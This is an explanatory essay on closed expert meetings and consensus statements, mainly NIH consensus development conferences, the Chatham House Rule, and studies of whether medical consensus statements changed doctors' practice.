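# Do closed expert meetings produce lasting consensus on the risks of new technologies?

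## What is a closed expert meeting, and what would a lasting consensus look like?

A closed expert meeting is one that only invited people may attend, or whose discussions the public and press may not hear. Governments, scientific bodies and foundations convene such meetings when a technology is new, its dangers are in dispute and few people understand it well. The participants review and debate the evidence, and often issue a consensus statement, a text setting out their shared view. Nuclear physicists have met in this way since the 1950s and molecular biologists since the 1970s. Researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) began more recently.

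Organisers hold these meetings in private because they expect experts to speak more frankly without an audience. They publish a statement because they expect the people who must act on it to take seriously a text that rivals have all accepted. Either expectation can be wrong. Experts can agree on a sentence because it commits nobody to anything, and doctors, companies or ministers can read a sound statement without changing what they do.

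Medicine offers the best evidence, because hospitals keep records of what doctors do. In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, began to hold consensus development conferences, at which an expert panel hears evidence in public, deliberates in private and issues a statement. By 1989 Canada and seven European countries had similar programmes, most of which started from the NIH model. McGlynn, Kosecoff and Brook, in *Format and Conduct of Consensus Development Conferences*, compared how all of these programmes worked. They looked at procedure because it may affect, intentionally or not, what a conference concludes or how readily people accept the conclusion.

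### Four ways to close a meeting

Organisers can restrict who attends, who listens, and what outsiders may attribute to each participant, and they can keep disagreement out of the published text. They can impose any of these restrictions without the others.

Control over attendance determines which arguments come up. If an organiser invites only the people building a technology, nobody in the room may know how it looks to those who will live near it, and later openness will not fix that. Control over who may listen is separate. A court admits spectators to a trial but sends the jury to a private room, and NIH used a similar arrangement. Baratz's *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* describes panels that took testimony before an audience, drafted their statement in closed session, and then read the draft aloud for comment.

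Restrictions on attribution apply after the meeting, when participants may be free to repeat an argument but not to say who made it. Outsiders can judge the argument on its merits but cannot tell whether a warning about a product came from the company that sells it or from a competitor.

Finally, a group can agree in full, agree by majority, or agree only once the objectors have given up, and the published text may look the same in each case. *Recommendations for Strengthening Consensus Development for Assessing Health Technologies* (Breart, Goodman and colleagues) advised organisers to decide before a conference begins what will count as consensus and how the statement will present anything less than full agreement, for example by citing minority opinions. Some panels measure agreement without requiring it. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for medical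 panels in which nine experts separately rate each use of a procedure from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), discuss the results face to face, and rate again. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) gives one definition of agreement, which is that all the panel's ratings fall within a three-point range. A panel of this kind could show how divided it was without naming anyone.

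### The Chatham House Rule

The best-known restriction on attribution is the Chatham House Rule, which Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, devised in 1927. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. In its code of conduct for members, Chatham House (2024) distinguishes the Rule from on-the-record meetings, where listeners may quote speakers by name, and off-the-record meetings, where nobody may publish the information at all. People often call any private meeting "off the record", but an outsider can learn the substance of a discussion held under the Rule and nothing from one that is strictly off the record.

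A 2001 version of the Rule was stricter and also barred participants from mentioning that they had received the information at a Chatham House meeting. The same document explains that the Rule lets people speak as individuals and express views that their organisations may not share, and that people relax when they need not worry about their reputation or the consequences of being quoted. The current code is meant for people who feel constrained by a perceived allegiance to an employer, a party, a government or an ideology. That describes many experts on a new technology, since the people who know most about it often work for the firms or agencies that develop it.

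Chatham House can expel a member who breaks the Rule, but any group may adopt it, and where the organisers cannot impose sanctions, it works only if participants feel morally bound to follow it. The Rule does not govern attendance or stop a group from publishing its conclusions. If participants choose to sign a joint statement, readers learn who endorsed the final text, but not who resisted which clause or what the group removed to keep a signature.

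### From agreement to conduct

An agreement reached in a private room changes the world outside only after several steps. The group has to turn its agreement into a published statement. The people it addresses have to learn of the statement, accept it, and then change what they do. Uptake, meaning those people's use of the statement, depends on every step, and any one of them can fail even if the others succeed.

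A consensus can lose substance even before publication, because a panel that must agree may keep only the points nobody objects to. Breart and colleagues wanted researchers to find out whether consensus findings reflect a real convergence of opinion or only the "least common denominator", the points that were least controversial from the start. In the second case, the panel members do agree, but their findings give others little to follow.

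A good statement may also fail to reach its readers, or reach them without changing much of what they do. Kaluzny's *Dissemination and Impact of Consensus Development Statements* reports that only 41 per cent of a national sample of US physicians had heard of the NIH programme. In Sweden, between 86 and 94 per cent of the target groups knew of a given conference, but only about 7 to 10 per cent of respondents said that the statement had led to some change in their practice.

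*The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (1996) separates the later steps more finely, distinguishing adoption (deciding to follow a recommendation) from adherence (following it regularly). The researchers sent questionnaires about two national vaccine recommendations to 3,014 family doctors and paediatricians in nine American states, and about two thirds replied.

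| Physicians who were or did each of these | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | Newer pertussis vaccine for fourth and fifth doses |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| Agreed | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Adopted | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Adhered | 30.1% | 35.2% |

Doctors ended up following the two recommendations at similar rates, but they dropped off at different stages. Many agreed with the pertussis vaccine recommendation but never adopted it, while most adopted the hepatitis B recommendation and then did not follow it regularly. More physicians adopted the hepatitis B recommendation than agreed with it, because 11 per cent adopted it without agreeing. A change in conduct therefore does not prove that a statement persuaded anyone. All of these figures come from doctors' reports about themselves, which may be too favourable.

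Losses of this size are common. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations and found a median adherence of 34 per cent. The largest loss came between adoption and adherence for drug recommendations, and earlier, between awareness and agreement, for recommendations on medical management.

Doctors are a fairly simple audience, since each one can decide to treat the next patient differently. Many statements on the risks of technology address companies and governments. Kaluzny points out that organisations adopt things quite differently from individuals, because internal coalitions matter and staff still have to carry out a decision made at the top. Acceptance is also harder to win from organisations. A minister may find a statement convincing and still doubt that a self-selected group had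 any right to speak on the matter. This doubt concerns legitimacy, which means acceptance by people who were not in the room that the group was entitled to speak.

### Three tests of durability

An agreement is durable if it survives new evidence, political pressure and changed incentives. Three tests can show whether it has.

One can ask the participants years later whether they still hold the view they agreed on. This reveals agreement that came more from fatigue or courtesy than from conviction. The answers need to be private, because people who have signed something in public have a reason to keep defending it.

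Another way to judge whether a consensus lasted is to check whether later panels kept it. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took 619 of the strongest recommendations in 11 guidelines from the two main American heart associations and looked for each in the next edition. The later panels kept 80.0 per cent, downgraded or reversed 9.2 per cent and left out 10.8 per cent. They kept 90.5 per cent of the recommendations that rested on several randomised trials and 73.7 per cent of those that rested on expert opinion. Experts who meet about a new technology are closer to the second group, since they have few trials or none, although cardiologists giving an opinion can draw on long clinical experience. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, new studies seldom explained the downgrades. Many may have come from experts reading the same research differently.

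This test needs a strict definition of change. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* counted a reversal only if the same society now advised against a practice it had once recommended and had not replaced it with a new test or treatment. Progress can make old advice obsolete without anyone having changed their mind about it. The test also needs a later panel, and often there is none. NIH regarded its own statements as historical documents after five years and rarely updated them, as Coulter and colleagues note, so many were never reconsidered by a second panel. When the same organisation appoints both panels, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between panels appointed by different organisations.

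The hardest test is whether people still follow the agreement when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A laboratory gives up nothing by promising not to run an experiment it had no plans to run. Its promise is tested when a rival runs the experiment and wins a prize for it. The three tests can also give different results. For example, scientists may abandon a view that a regulator has already written into law, while people continue to act on it because the law requires them to.

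### The counterfactual problem

Conduct may change after a meeting for reasons that have nothing to do with the meeting. To credit the meeting with the change, one has to know what would have happened without it.

In an invented example, 40 per cent of hospitals follow a safety practice in the first year of a ten-year record, and the share rises by 2 percentage points every year. Experts meet at the end of the fifth year and recommend the practice. The record shows no effect of the meeting, because the later figures all continue the earlier trend. A simple before-and-after comparison would still show a gain of 10 points, because the share averages 44 per cent over the five years before the meeting and 54 per cent over the five years after it.

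Statisticians handle this with an interrupted time series, which takes the continued earlier trend as the counterfactual. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the outcome, T is time, and X is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. When T is counted from the meeting, β₁ is the trend before it, β₂ is any sudden jump at the meeting, and β₃ is any change in the slope afterwards. In the invented case, β₁ is 2, and β₂ and β₃ are both zero. If a meeting worked, β₂ or β₃ would differ from zero.

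Staff on an adolescent psychiatric ward changed the surroundings to reduce self-harm, but the rate had already been falling for two years. *Environmental changes to reduce self-harm on an adolescent inpatient psychiatric ward* allowed for that trend and found no significant reduction from the changes.

Even after allowing for the earlier trend, something other than the meeting may explain a change in practice. In Norway, doctors performed fewer ultrasound examinations per pregnancy after a consensus conference on the subject, but the national Health Directorate had also endorsed the conference statement as the official guideline, and Kaluzny suggests that such factors may have mattered more than the statement itself. Comparing people who know of a statement with people who do not is no more reliable. American doctors who had heard of a breast cancer conference complied more with its advice,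 but the same difference between the groups existed before the conference. Allowing for the trend also assumes that it would have continued without the meeting, when a practice that was about to level off might have kept rising because of the meeting.

The method also requires data that risk experts seldom have. Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on a single day in January 2005, using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart disease. There is no such series for a statement about a disaster that has never happened. For most cases outside medicine, the counterfactual has to come from weaker evidence, such as what laboratories or governments were planning before the experts met.

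The main cases differ in which restrictions they combined.

| Case | Who could attend | Who could listen | Attribution of remarks | Published dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH consensus development conferences, from 1977 | Chosen panel and speakers; open audience | Public for testimony, panel alone for drafting | Open for testimony, not for drafting | Possible, rare |
| Danish lay consensus conferences, where citizens question experts and write the report | Chosen citizens and experts; open audience | Public for questioning, citizens alone for drafting | Open for questioning, not for drafting | Possible |
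| Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, 1975 | Invited scientists, lawyers and some journalists | Those present; reporters held their stories until the end | Allowed afterwards | No separate minority report |
| Pugwash conferences on nuclear arms, from 1957 | Invited individuals | Those present | Restricted | Not usual |
| US biosecurity board's review of bird-flu papers, 2011–12 | Appointed members and invited experts | Those present | Restricted | Vote counts |
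| US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee | Officials and staff | Those present | Full transcripts after about five years | Named dissenting votes |
| AI safety meetings | Invited participants | Usually those present | Often restricted, by the Chatham House Rule or more tightly | Varies |

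## How did the NIH consensus conferences reach agreement?

### Why NIH started them

In the 1970s members of the US Congress complained that the results of publicly funded medical research reached patients unevenly. At a Senate hearing in June 1976 the NIH director accepted that researchers would have to take more responsibility for how their work affected the quality and cost of care. In a plan his office circulated the following February, NIH (1977) argued that some proven treatments spread too slowly, that doctors adopted others before anyone had validated them, and that for most diseases nobody was responsible for distinguishing the proven treatments from the unvalidated ones.

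The plan called for a "technical consensus", in which those who knew most about a disease would agree on whether a new finding was valid, safe and ready for use. A second body, representing the people who deliver, finance and regulate health care, would then judge whether the finding was practical and affordable. NIH wanted to avoid regulating or setting binding standards because it thought doing so would threaten its research.

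The resulting programme was narrower than this plan. A separate federal centre took on the economic, legal and ethical questions for a time, but budget cuts stopped its work in 1981, according to Baratz. NIH also dropped the idea that the most knowledgeable people should reach agreement themselves. By the late 1980s, its staff searched the literature for anything proposed panellists had published and looked for people who had taken no public position on the topic.

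### Choosing the topic, the questions and the panel

A conference usually took 12 to 15 months to prepare. NIH's institutes suggested most of the topics. A suitable topic affected many patients, was in dispute or showed a gap between knowledge and practice, and had enough research behind it to answer the conference's questions. The answers were also supposed to rest on technical grounds and not mainly on the panel's value judgements.

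Political pressure could override these criteria. Markle and Chubin (1987), in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, traced the origins of a 1983 conference on liver transplants. In 1980 NIH staff had judged the operation still largely experimental, and the officials Markle and Chubin interviewed thought a conference premature. The conference went ahead because Congress, the press and the Surgeon General wanted it. The panel's statement did not discuss payment, but a great deal of money depended on how it described the operation, because Medicare, the federal insurance scheme, did not pay for experimental procedures.

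A planning committee of NIH staff, outside experts and the future panel chair wrote the questions, usually four to six per conference. University of Michigan evaluators Wortman, Vinokur and Sechrest found that only five of 84 questions from conferences held between 1980 and 1982 concerned economic, legal or ethical matters. One staff member told them that NIH "doesn't have political science here".

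The planners could also leave out a question because science had no answer yet. Before a conference on Reye's syndrome, a dangerous childhood illness, they dropped the most urgent question, which was whether aspirin was linked to the disease. Members of the audience and some panellists raised it anyway, and the panel had to add a short passage on it to its statement. This happened only because part of the conference was public. Within a year, another federal health agency made a fairly definitive pronouncement on the link.

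NIH tried two kinds of panel. Balanced panels had equal numbers of advocates on each side, and neutral panels had experts with no published opinion on the topic. Discussions on balanced panels reportedly tended to become unproductive arguments, so NIH settled on neutral ones. Under rules NIH published in the 2000s, a panel had 9 to 16 members, including researchers, practising clinicians, statisticians and representatives of the public, and no member could have a financial or career interest in the topic. People with strong views could still speak at the conferences.

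Because the panelists started with no declared position, their agreement was easier to reach but less informative. When rivals sign the same text, outsiders learn that the evidence was strong enough to change at least some rivals' minds.

Neutral panels were not especially diverse. According to the Michigan evaluation, Harvard, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo Medical School each had someone at more than half of the conferences, and panellists and speakers were often acquaintances of NIH staff. Seven of twelve panels included a lawyer, ethicist or other non-medical specialist, but five of those seven never discussed a legal, ethical or other non-medical question.

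### Two and a half days

The conference itself alternated between open and closed sessions. The details changed over the years, but the usual order was as follows.

| When | What happened | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the conference | The panel reviewed its material and outlined possible answers | Closed |
| Day 1 and the morning of day 2 | Experts testified, and the panel and audience questioned them | Open |
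| Evening of day 1; afternoon and night of day 2 | The panel drafted its statement | Closed |
| Morning of day 3 | The chair read the draft aloud, and the audience commented | Open |
| Later on day 3 | The panel revised the draft, in about three hours | Closed |
| Afternoon of day 3 | The panel presented its findings to reporters | Open to the press |
| Following weeks | The panel corrected errors and wording | Closed |

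Between 200 and 1,100 people attended each conference, depending on the topic. Each speaker had 15 to 30 minutes, and about half an hour of discussion followed every hour of talks. The panel then met in private, without the scientists who had testified. Two coordinators from the NIH, which sponsored the conferences, sat in to check statistics and to keep out recommendations aimed at particular people or agencies.

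The panel stayed in session on the second night until it agreed on a draft, sometimes into the early hours, because the draft had to be read in public the next morning. A panel on hepatitis C in 2002 finished at about half past three. Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science who has studied the programme closely, objects that such hours favour the opinions of whoever has the stamina to keep arguing. In the weeks before the final version, the panel could improve the wording and correct factual errors, but it made no changes of substance, according to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*.

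NIH's child health institute ran its conferences differently. Its panels first met 12 to 18 months before the conference, wrote a full draft report, circulated it for written comment and used the public meeting to hear objections and new data. This left less work for the last night, but these conferences cost more, at about $275,000 each.

### What the demand for agreement did to the text

A panel that could not agree could publish a minority opinion. The Institute of Medicine's *Consensus Development at the NIH* reports that this had happened only twice by 1990, although NIH had held more than forty conferences by 1986. Some of this agreement is to be expected from panels chosen for their neutrality, but some may have come from tired members giving in. Readers cannot tell how much from the statements, because NIH had no standard definition of consensus.

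The NIH consensus statements were quite varied, although early critics had feared that panels forced to agree would produce "bland generalities". Kahan, Kanouse and Winkler (1984), in *Variations in the Content and Style of NIH Consensus Statements, 1979-1983*, analysed 24 of the statements for the RAND Corporation and found that they differed in how discursive, didactic and scholarly they were. Since all the panels followed much the same procedure, the procedure alone cannot have made a statement vague.

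The RAND researchers recommended the didactic style, which gives doctors detailed practical guidance and distinguishes between groups of patients. They expected doctors to be more likely to act on it, but an analysis of texts could not show whether doctors did. NIH later asked panels to add a short section of conclusions. A science writer also joined the drafting twice, but both times the panellists would not accept outside editing.

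In 1989 NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, to suggest improvements. The institute's committee did most of its work at a one-day meeting, so it relied on a procedure even shorter than the one it was judging. NIH had also told it to leave aside whether the conferences changed medical practice, a restriction that the committee found too narrow. Its advice on procedure, in the Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Function* (1990), included the following:

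- Besides defining consensus in advance and publishing minority opinions, as Breart and colleagues also advised, a panel should print its definition in the statement and say so if nobody dissented.
- Staff should grade the evidence by quality, and speakers should present findings that had not passed peer review only in exceptional cases.
- NIH should try professional facilitators, to keep forceful members from dominating, and conferences of up to four days.

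The evaluators disagreed about how to reduce the pressure on the night session. Wortman and Vinokur had proposed in 1982 that panellists write first drafts of their answers before the conference. The committee thought that drafting early would lead panellists to partly make up their minds before hearing the testimony. A rushed night session and a panel that prejudges the evidence are both real dangers, and with only two and a half days available, reducing one tends to increase the other. The committee was also divided on whether the panel chair should help plan the conference, and it reported this disagreement openly, as it wanted NIH panels to do with theirs.

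In *Recommendations for Program Structure*, the Institute of Medicine also urged NIH to cover economic, social and ethical questions, if necessary by appointing a second panel, and to state plainly that the programme existed to change behaviour. These proposals would have restored much of what the 1977 plan had assigned to a separate body.

By the 2000s, panels were receiving a systematic review of the research and meeting to discuss it about a month before the conference. But the conference still lasted two and a half days, panels still drafted their statements on the second night, and the statements still concentrated on safety and efficacy.

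### How the programme spread and ended

Organisers abroad adopted the expert panel and the public testimony but not the public reading of the draft. Of the ten programmes that McGlynn, Kosecoff and Brook compared, only the NIH one presented a finished draft to an audience and then revised it. French guidance issued in 1999 also placed the public session before the drafting. Several European programmes gave more room to ethics, cost and policy than NIH did.

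NIH held a consensus conference on gestational diabetes on 4–6 March 2013 (NIH, *Previous Conference Statements*) and formally retired its consensus programme later that year, after more than 160 statements (NIH Office of Disease Prevention, *Consensus Development Program*). Fins (2016), reviewing Solomon's *Making Medical Knowledge*, is therefore wrong to say that the programme lasted until 2003.

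The office explained that few organisations had reviewed medical evidence when the programme began, but that many now did, including the US Preventive Services Task Force and the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews clinical trials. By this explanation, the programme had been valuable because it reviewed the evidence, which other bodies could do without having a dozen people meet in private until they agreed.

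### Were the disputes already over?

Solomon doubts that the conferences settled much. In a 2007 essay and a 2015 book, she argues that they "miss the intended window of epistemic opportunity" because they usually took place after researchers had reached agreement. NIH held consensus conferences only on topics with solid evidence, and it sent topics with weaker evidence to a different kind of meeting. In her view, a panel that received a thorough review of the evidence had little left to decide.

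She adds that the safeguards covered only some kinds of bias. Neutral panels kept out commercial interests and scientists defending their own results, but the format did not prevent bias from the order of speakers, pressure from colleagues or lack of sleep. She concludes that the conferences were a ritual that gave existing findings authority and put them into language that doctors and the public could use. She sees some value in this but distinguishes it from resolving a controversy.

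NIH's own descriptions support her account of the later years. John Ferguson, who directed the programme for many years, wrote in 1993 that organisers often knew the likely outcome and used the conference to inform the profession. Near the end of the programme, NIH described the conferences as suited to topics on which strong evidence existed but had not reached everyday practice. Her account fits the early programme less well. In 1978 the NIH director wanted "to hasten resolution of scientific issues", and the liver transplant and Reye's syndrome conferences both took place while important questions were still open. Markle and Chubin also thought the conferences were predictable, but because political negotiation beforehand had shaped the result.

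One of Solomon's two main examples is the 1994 conference on *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach and duodenal ulcers. By then, she says, the important trials were complete, and researchers and many leading clinicians accepted that antibiotics should be used. The philosophers Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply, in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, that the panel did more than repeat this. It recommended antibiotics for every infected patient with an ulcer, but found too little evidence to treat infected people without symptoms, and no convincing evidence for treating those who had indigestion without an ulcer. Doctors deciding whom to treat need those limits as much as the main finding. It is less clear whether the panel worked out the limits itself, because nobody has documented what specialists thought about these patients before the conference.

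Her other example is the 2002 conference on hepatitis C, which she says repeated what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had announced a year earlier. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel answer that the FDA had merely approved the drug ribavirin, while the panel identified the best treatment, ribavirin combined with pegylated interferon, a longer-acting form of an older drug. This overstates the contrast, because the FDA's notice concerned the use of ribavirin with interferon, and it approved ribavirin as a separate product so that doctors could vary the combination. But they are right that approving a drug does not rank it against other treatments, and the panel did rank them. It based its ranking on existing studies, one of them still unpublished, so it assembled knowledge that specialists already had.

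NIH recorded the hepatitis C conference, which also gives a rare view of how a public reading could influence the panel's text. About 300 people attended and made more than 50 comments on the draft. They challenged old or low estimates of how common the disease was, asked about doses for particular patients, pointed out missing studies and warned that some wording could affect what insurers would pay for. The panel used some of these suggestions in its final text.

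Most of the speakers seem to have been academics, including some who had testified on the previous days, and they queued for the microphone until time ran out. Few were ordinary members of the public. One patients' representative asked the panel to advise against any alcohol until researchers knew how much was safe. In practice, the reading let specialists whom NIH had kept off the panel check the work of the less specialised people who had replaced them. Conventional peer review might have caught the same errors, but the panel would have had to wait for it.

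Michael Wilde, a philosopher at the University of Kent, questions whether a review of the evidence can settle a dispute by itself. Reviewers disagree about which studies to include and how much weight to give each. Even when they agree, Wilde points out in a review of the book *Making Medical Knowledge*, the results come from trials that often exclude many kinds of patient. A drug for high blood pressure may work in trial participants, while doctors still disagree about whether it will work in patients from another ethnic group, because different mechanisms may raise their blood pressure. Deliberation may be a good way to decide how far the results apply.

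Solomon thinks the experts who compile the evidence can make this judgement more easily than a panel can. Wilde answers that that depends on who is on the panel. The practising clinicians on NIH panels knew the kinds of patients that trials leave out, but the rules excluded the people who had studied the treatment most closely.

Panels that met on the same question did not always agree, which is hard to explain if they only announced what researchers had already concluded. The first NIH conference, in 1977, dealt with screening for breast cancer. The first Danish medical consensus conference took up the subject in 1983, reached a different conclusion and did not recommend general mammography even for women over 50. The six-year gap may account for part of the difference. Solomon attributes it to countries' different resources and values, which can lead one health service to decline to pay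 for screening that another offers. If he is right, the panels decided whether the benefit was worth the cost, which the evidence had left open. NIH's criteria were meant to exclude topics that depended on such judgements, but the topic of its first conference did depend on one.

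## Did medical consensus statements change what doctors did?

Researchers have used patient records, cancer registries and doctors' own accounts of their work to check whether medical consensus statements changed practice. In most cases practice stayed the same or kept changing at the pace it had before the experts met. It changed markedly around the time of a few statements, usually when a clinical trial, a government body or the fear of lawsuits was pushing doctors in the same direction.

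### Hospital records in Washington State

RAND researchers, who had analysed the wording of the NIH statements, also checked whether doctors followed them. They reviewed the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington State and compared their care with 12 recommendations from four NIH panels. The panels had dealt with breast cancer surgery, hormone-receptor tests on breast tumours, caesarean birth and coronary bypass surgery. The records covered the two years before each conference and about a year starting some months after it.

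The team concluded that the conferences mostly failed to change practice, although they had moderate success in reaching the right doctors. Sox's *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns* gives the figures for four of the recommendations.

| Recommended care | Two years before the conference | Year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the breast and armpit lymph nodes for early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
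| Oestrogen-receptor test on every primary breast tumour | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Attempt at vaginal birth by low-risk women with an earlier caesarean | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| X-ray of the heart's arteries at first admission for unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% |

All four figures ended higher than they began, but only the receptor test was significantly more common after the conference than in the whole period before it. Even that result is weak evidence that the conference had an effect, because use of the test was already rising. It rose by 24 percentage points between the two years before the conference and by only 8 points over the longer interval that followed. As in the invented example of the ten-year hospital record, comparing averages makes an existing trend look like an effect. The slowdown does not prove that the conference failed, since at the old rate use of the test would soon have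 passed 100 per cent.

Attempted vaginal births rose faster after the conference than before it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study may have been too small to show whether the conference had an effect. It included 573 breast cancer patients, or about 190 in each period if they were evenly spread, and a rise from 79 to 84 per cent in groups of that size could easily be chance. The vaginal birth figures covered only low-risk women with an earlier caesarean, so those groups may have been smaller still.

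Across all the recommendations, compliance improved more slowly after the conferences than before them. It was still below 50% on 6 of the 11 criteria Sox counts. He infers that doctors generally knew standards were changing, regardless of how much attention they paid to the conferences.

RAND's *Changing Practice Patterns in the Management of Primary Breast Cancer* (1990) looked more closely at the 573 breast cancer records and found no change in the type of mastectomy (removal of the breast) that surgeons performed. The panel had advised surgeons to do a biopsy first and discuss the options with the patient before operating, but they became no more likely to do so. Doctors had explicitly recorded how far the cancer had spread in only 4 per cent of patients before surgery and 29 per cent after it, a serious gap that the conference had not addressed. RAND recommended that future conferences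 concentrate on areas where practice most needed to improve, and that NIH encourage follow-up programmes in each state.

Ten hospitals in one state are a narrow basis for judging a national programme, but a study of prostate cancer with broader data gave a similar result. *The Consensus Development Program* (Sherman, Potosky and colleagues, 1992) used federal cancer registries to follow treatment before and after an NIH conference in June 1987. The share of eligible patients who received the recommended treatments grew no faster after the conference than before it. One of the researchers, John Ferguson of NIH, directed the consensus programme, so the finding is hard to attribute to hostile evaluators.

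Poor publicity could explain some of these failures. RAND's wider evaluation, *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989), also studied how NIH spread its findings. According to Kaluzny's summary, specialists were more likely than generalists to hear of a statement. After adjusting for specialty and type of practice, reading the general medical journal that printed most of the statements made no difference to whether doctors heard of them. Posting statements directly to doctors worked better, and in the St Louis area significantly more of the doctors who received one by post knew of the conference and its advice. If lack of awareness had been the main obstacle, a statement that nearly every doctor knew about should have changed practice.

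### Ontario doctors who knew and agreed

Canadian researchers led by Jonathan Lomas of McMaster University studied a consensus statement that recommended fewer caesarean sections. The statement was nationally endorsed and widely distributed to the profession. The team surveyed Ontario hospitals and obstetricians before and after its release and compared their answers with hospital discharge data.

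Between 87 and 94 per cent of the obstetricians knew of the statement, and between 82.5 and 85 per cent agreed with it. A third of the obstetricians and hospitals said they had changed their practice because of it. For women who had already had a caesarean, obstetricians reported that the share having another fell from 72.2 to 61.1 per cent.

In the hospital data, actual caesarean rates were 15 to 49 per cent higher than the rates obstetricians reported in the survey, and they departed only slightly from their earlier upward trend. From the survey alone, the researchers would have concluded that the consensus statement had worked.

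The obstetricians may have answered honestly but more readily remembered the cases in which they had followed the advice. They also knew the statement less well than they thought, since they answered only 67 per cent of questions about its content correctly. Their attitudes were already in line with it before its release, which means that much of the agreement the survey found was not due to the statement.

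The researchers concluded that a statement may make doctors more willing to consider changing their practice, but that rapid change is unlikely unless someone adds incentives or removes disincentives. Ontario had done little of either. *Retailing Research* (Lomas, 1993) describes how Canada's provincial governments, which paid most doctors' fees, responded to public pressure over caesarean rates by setting up committees. Physicians had a large say on these committees, and the governments avoided imposing any financial penalty for unnecessary operations.

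### Sweden and Norway

Johnsson's *Evaluation of the Consensus Conference Program in Sweden* reports a 1985 survey of all 1,668 hospital doctors in supervisory posts whose specialties were covered by the first four Swedish conferences. The sample was unusually complete, with 86 per cent replying. Nearly all the respondents knew of the conference in their own field, but no more than about one in ten reported any resulting change in practice.

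That low figure is ambiguous, because senior doctors who already followed the advice would have reported no change, just like those who ignored it. The Ontario findings also make it hard to assume that doctors who did report a change had made one. The Swedish survey is therefore weak evidence about what doctors did, although it is strong evidence about their awareness of the advice.

Swedish conferences also addressed the people who organise and pay for care. *Consensus Development Conferences in Sweden* used questionnaires and interviews to examine how the first five conferences influenced health administrators and politicians. According to Kaluzny, 99 per cent of the administrators and 85 per cent of the politicians knew about the conferences. Fewer knew the outcome of any particular conference. Awareness was 67 per cent for the recommendations on surgery to improve sight and 49 per cent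 for those on imaging liver tumours. These figures are high for busy officials, but officials may know about a recommendation and still not pay for it.

Kaluzny reviews three national evaluations in which researchers compared recommendations with actual practice. Only the Norwegian researchers found an effect, the fall in ultrasound examinations during pregnancy. Norway registered ultrasound procedures nationwide, so they did not have to rely on doctors' memories. But nobody can separate the effect of the experts' agreement from that of the Health Directorate's endorsement. The two may have worked together. The conference produced a text that the directorate could adopt, which may have given doctors a reason to follow it.

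### Did the 1990 breast cancer conference change surgery?

The strongest apparent success of the NIH programme also came from Washington State. In June 1990 an NIH panel on early breast cancer recommended that most patients have breast-conserving surgery, which removes the tumour and keeps the rest of the breast. Lazovich, White and colleagues (1997), in *Change in the use of breast-conserving surgery in western Washington*, followed 13,541 women in a regional cancer registry from 1983 to 1993. Among women with stage I cancer, the less advanced of the two stages studied, use of the operation rose from 44.8 per cent in the five years before the panel met to 54.9 per cent afterwards. For stage II it rose from 25.8 to 35.2 per cent.

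After the conference, a woman's chance of keeping her breast also depended less on her age, her education, the county she lived in and the type of hospital that treated her. Lazovich and colleagues concluded that the conference had an effect, particularly on groups that had been least likely to have breast-conserving surgery.

Whether the conference caused the rise is another matter. Harvey Fineberg, whose work Sox describes, set out four tests for crediting published research with a change in practice:

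- What was the trend before publication?
- Did doctors know of the findings?
- Did the findings imply that practice should change?
- Did practice change after publication and not before?

Fineberg applied these tests to 28 studies of how clinical trials had influenced doctors. Only ten had usable data, and only two of those gave strong evidence that the trials had changed practice. Consensus conferences are therefore not unusual in having little detectable effect on practice.

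The trend before 1990 is the hardest part of the breast cancer case to interpret. In 1985 a large American randomised trial found that women survived equally well with either operation, so surgeons had a good reason to change five years before the panel met. National figures suggest at first that they did not. In *Minimal Increase in Use of Breast-Conserving Surgery from 1986 to 1990*, Nattinger, Gottlieb and colleagues (1996) examined Medicare hospital claims for women aged 65 to 79. Breast-conserving surgery made up 14.1 per cent of these women's operations in 1986 and 15.0 per cent in 1990, and only New England had an increase.

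The baseline consists of only two years, so it would miss any changes between them. Because it is so flat, almost any later rise would seem to have been caused by the panel. The claims also covered only older women admitted to hospital.

*What drove changes in the use of breast conserving surgery* (Du, Freeman and Syblik, 2000) used monthly data on 169,466 women with early breast cancer in nine areas of the United States from 1983 to 1995. It applied the interrupted time series method described earlier, but with three interruptions instead of one. These were, in order, the trial, First Lady Nancy Reagan's decision to have a mastectomy in 1987, and the NIH statement. The study estimated a separate starting level and slope for use of the surgery in each of the four resulting periods.

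| Event | Immediate change in use of breast-conserving surgery | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results | Up 5.54 percentage points | Flat |
| Nancy Reagan's mastectomy | Down 3.55 points | Rising |
| NIH consensus statement | Up 2.37 points | Rising at about the same rate |

Before the trial, and again after each of the two later events, use rose by 0.24 to 0.28 points a month, and the differences between these slopes were not statistically significant. After the NIH statement, use jumped (a positive β₂ in the earlier equation), but the slope stayed about the same (a β₃ of about zero). The jump equalled about eight to ten months of growth at the existing rate. It was less than half the size of the trial's effect, and smaller than the drop caused by one patient's widely reported choice.

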